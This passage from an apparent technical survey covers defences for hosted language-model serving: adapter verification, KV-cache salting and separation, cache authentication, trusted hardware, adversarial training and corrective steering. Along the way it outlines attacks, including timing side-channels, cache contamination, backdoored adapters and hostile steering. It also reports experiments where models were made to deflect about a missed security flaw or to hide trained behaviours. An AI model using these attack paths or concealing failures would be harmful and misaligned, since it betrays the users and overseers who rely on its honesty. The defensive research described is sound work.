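Verification is also slow for the largest models, which can exceed a terabyte. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that developers must measure and sign a model again after each round of fine-tuning or quantisation, and that this takes longer on ordinary processors as models grow. Adapters are much faster to check. In *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) needed about a second to compute an identifying code for a 40 MB adapter,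 and 0.06 seconds when the file was already in memory. Time is therefore no reason to skip the check on an adapter, though the user still needs to scan or test the adapter for a backdoor.

### Keeping customers' caches apart

A salt stops one customer from reusing another's cached states, but only if every cache uses it when looking up states. Large services often have a cache on each server and a shared store behind them. Song and colleagues examined three pieces of software that connect vLLM to such stores. All three looked up states by the text and a rough description of the model, leaving out both the salt and the adapter. The shared store therefore treated requests that differed only in salt or adapter as the same, even though vLLM's own cache kept them apart.

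Even without an attacker, a model's answers can change if it runs one adapter but loads cached states computed with another. This mismatch lowered accuracy from 94% to 64%. The missing salt also reopened the timing attack that salts are meant to prevent. An attacker who timed the responses could pick out a victim's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time.

The researchers' remedy is a rule for naming entries in the store. Let $x$ be the text and $c$ the configuration, including the adapter and the version of the weights. Then

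$$KV(x, c_1) \neq KV(x, c_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{ID}(x, c_1) \neq \text{ID}(x, c_2)$$

If two configurations produce different states for the same text, the store must give those states different identifiers. For example, a legal adapter and a medical adapter would have separate entries for the same system prompt. If two customers aren't allowed to share states, their states must also have different identifiers, even when the states would be identical.

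In tests on vLLM and SGLang, this rule eliminated the unsafe reuse and added no measurable delay when the system found a stored entry. But storage for twelve shared openings grew from 214 MB to 856 MB when four configurations used them. When the store was too small for the extra entries, the system handled 15 requests a second instead of 42. Operators also need to check which release they run, because SGLang 0.5.20 already kept salted requests apart in the shared store and an earlier release didn't.

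Giving every user a separate cache is simpler but repeats computation when many people send the same text. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) proposes sharing only entries that appear to contain nothing private, and reports up to 2.66 times the throughput of full separation. This is a sensible compromise for privacy, but it doesn't address contamination, because the cached states of a public FAQ page can be contaminated even though the page contains nothing private.

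Providers can also give customers who don't trust one another separate copies of the serving engine. Wang and colleagues note in *BlockJack* that each copy has its own pool of memory, so a faulty table entry can't lead to another customer's states. But the provider loses the savings from processing different customers' requests together and sharing cached states between them.

### Authenticating stored states

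Separation controls who can reuse a state, but it doesn't detect a change to the stored numbers. Yamamoto and Matsuura's checksum, described in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), detects such changes. When vLLM finishes a block of cached states, it computes a hash of the vectors and stores it with the block's other records. Before each reuse, it computes the hash again, and if the two differ, it discards the block and recomputes the states from the text.

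The low measured overhead may not carry over to a busy service, because the tests sent one request at a time on a machine where the processor and graphics chip share memory. On most servers, vLLM would have to copy about 2.25 MiB for each block of 16 tokens, or about 1.4 GiB for a 10,000-token prompt, so the overhead could be much higher. The check would also miss a fault that occurs after it runs but before the model reads the block.

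A plain checksum is designed to catch accidental errors such as bit flips. An intruder who can rewrite both a block and its stored checksum can make them match. A *message authentication code*, the kind of secret-key code Brito and Baquero used for communicating agents, prevents this. It guarantees only that someone with the key approved the states, so an insider with the key can still approve harmful ones.

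Neither kind of code catches misdirected reads like those in *BlockJack*. Catching them requires a separate record of which request may use each block. *KVGuard* (2026) applies a similar idea to programming errors. It caught all 29 past cache bugs that its developers collected from vLLM and SGLang, and found 8 new violations, so requests can end up with the wrong states even without an attack. It slowed token generation by 3.0% on vLLM and 7.4% on SGLang. Its developers recommend it for testing and investigating incidents.

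None of these checks would detect HijackKV's contaminated passages, because the system computes those states itself and stores them correctly, so every code matches. The operator still needs to recompute states or keep separate caches.

### Protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer whose hardware shields its contents from everything else on the machine, including the operator's software. It can also sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, called attestation. For a hosted model, the shielding could keep an administrator from reading the weights and activations, and attestation could show customers that the provider was running the software it had promised.

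The KV cache is hard to protect because it is so large. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) reports that fast serving systems deliberately keep it outside the protected area, and that providers almost always store it and send it between machines unencrypted. An attacker who intercepts states in transit, as in one version of History Swapping, would exploit this gap. Encryption would hide the states from an intruder, but the system would also need an authentication code to detect changes reliably.

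Protected hardware runs a backdoored adapter the same way it runs a clean one. Attestation can prove which adapter the provider loaded, and this helps a customer who already knows that the adapter is safe.

### Training against internal changes

Two methods from 2024 try to make the model itself harder to disrupt. *Latent adversarial training* resembles ordinary training against hostile prompts, except that the attack changes activations instead of text. At each step, an optimiser searches for a change $\delta$ that makes the model behave as badly as possible. Training then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model behaves well anyway:

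$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon}\ L(\theta, x, \delta)$$

$L$ measures how bad the answer to $x$ is, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. Suppose a model refuses when some internal score is above 1, and a harmful request scores 2. If $\delta$ can lower the score by up to 1.5, then in the worst case the score falls to 0.5 and the model complies. To prevent this, training has to raise the request's score above 2.5. A change that lowers the score by 3 could still succeed, because it is larger than any change used in training.

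Zou and colleagues introduced *circuit breakers*, a training method that pushes a model's internal states for harmful text away from their original directions while keeping those for ordinary text close to where they were. When the model starts to produce something harmful, it no longer has the states it would need to continue, and its output tends to break down. The method doesn't require identifying how the attack began, so in principle it could help against steering vectors.

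Herbster and colleagues point out that developers have to apply both methods before an attack. Developers also have to decide what counts as bad behaviour, because training a model to keep refusing dangerous requests doesn't teach it to resist an injected preference for Coca-Cola.

Later evaluations of related training give reasons for caution. Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of fine-tuning security paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning. Defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and their success depended on the model and its earlier safety training. These tests concerned attacks through fine-tuning, so they don't show how well either 2024 method resists steering or an altered cache. In work closer to that question, Rivera and Africa found in 2025 that training models to detect steering made them easier to steer. However, *Refusal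 geometry reflects refusal training* found that more varied refusal training could make refusal harder to remove. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of training on each kind of internal attack they care about.

### Correcting activations during generation

Steering can also serve as a defence. In work from April 2026, Herbster and colleagues used it to restore honesty and compassion in models whose system prompts instructed them to be dishonest or dismissive. In the honesty tests, for example, a model had missed a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The system prompt instructed the model to deflect, but a good answer had to disclose the failure.

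They compared a fixed steering vector with two methods that act only when an activation looks misaligned. Both measure how far the activation $h$ lies along the honesty direction $\hat{v}$, giving a score $\rho = h \cdot \hat{v}$. If $\rho$ is above a threshold $m$, they do nothing. Below it, the first method moves the score to a set target $s$, and the second reflects it across the threshold:

$$h' = h + (s - \rho)\,\hat{v} \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + 2\alpha(m - \rho)\,\hat{v}$$

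Let $m = 1$, $s = 5$ and $\alpha = 1$. An activation with a score of −2 moves to 5 with the target method and to 4 with the mirror method. An activation with a score of 0.5, just below the threshold, moves to 5 with the target method but only to 1.5 with the mirror method. The mirror method therefore disturbs borderline activations much less.

The table shows average scores out of 100 for Llama 3.3 70B, as judged by another AI model. Coherence covers fluency, grammar and structure.

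| Prompt and steering | Honesty | Coherence in honesty tests | Compassion | Coherence in compassion tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 | 81 | 94 |
| Bad prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Bad prompt, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
| Bad prompt, target method | 77 | 87 | 75 | 91 |
| Bad prompt, mirror method | 62 | 89 | 71 | 95 |

Steering recovered most of the lost compassion, but honesty stayed well below its normal level. Steering also lowered coherence by 6–8 points in the honesty tests. This loss was small partly because the researchers chose only settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. In longer conversations, the fixed vector made the model repeat itself much more than the mirror method did.

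Steering reduced performance more on a test of general knowledge, where the unsteered model scored 82%. Honesty steering lowered this to 79% with the mirror method and 66% with the target method. Llama's activations on ordinary questions often fell on the "dishonest" side of the threshold, so the target method kept correcting text that didn't need it. None of the methods noticeably slowed the model when it handled one request at a time.

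These attacks came through text, so the main results provide little evidence about latent ones. Two further tests are more relevant because the misbehaviour came from the weights. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, after which 41% of its answers on a test of emergent misalignment were misaligned. Steering with a vector from the original model reduced this to 24% with the target method and 21% with the mirror method. In the second, an AI investigator tried to uncover behaviours that other researchers had trained models to hide. It succeeded 83–91% of the time when it could steer the model towards honesty, compared with 42–44% without steering. An operator might use the same technique to question a model with a suspicious adapter before deploying it.

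The method may be less effective when a system reuses cached states. When the researchers steered only the answer and left the prompt's states unchanged, honesty reached 38–42 points instead of 62–77. A system that loads its prompt from a cache would have a similar limitation unless it also applied the steering when it built the cache. The researchers did not test altered caches or hostile steering vectors. A correction at one layer also can't undo a change introduced at a later layer.

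Herbster and colleagues also leave the effect of corrective vectors on refusal for future work. Other vectors that looked harmless have weakened refusal, so an operator should test whether a corrective vector does too.

### Matching protections to attackers

The table matches each protection to the attackers who might target a hosted service. The entries for training and corrective steering are the least certain, because researchers have tested these two protections against few of these attacks.

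| Protection | Supplier of a component | Insider or intruder | Attacker who induces hardware faults | Ordinary tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Helps if administrators reject the component | Stops those without permission | No | Stops direct changes |
| Signatures | Identifies the supplier; doesn't show harm | Detects replaced files, if servers check | No | No |
| Cache separation | No | No | Helps if each customer has a separate engine | Stops contamination across customers |
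| Authenticated caches | No | Detects changes by anyone without the secret key | Detects altered states | No |
| Protected hardware | No | Protects whatever stays inside it | Unclear | No |
| Training against internal changes | Possible, if the component doesn't undo the training | Possible | Untested | Untested |
| Corrective steering | Partly, in tests on fine-tuned models | Untested | Untested | Untested |

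A provider can use all of these protections and also run an output classifier on a separate machine. The easiest useful steps are probably to leave unneeded functions off, check signatures automatically and ensure shared stores apply salts. Authentication matters most when cached states leave the server that computed them, because more people and machines can then reach them.

None of these protections can be enforced on someone who runs an open-weight model alone. That person can skip the signature check, remove the corrective vector and keep a private cache that nobody else authenticates. Resistance built into the weights is harder to remove because there is no separate file to delete, but the person can still fine-tune the model to remove it. The same measures can protect an honest home user from a dishonest supplier. That user has good reason to check signatures and test adapters, because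 nobody else will do it.
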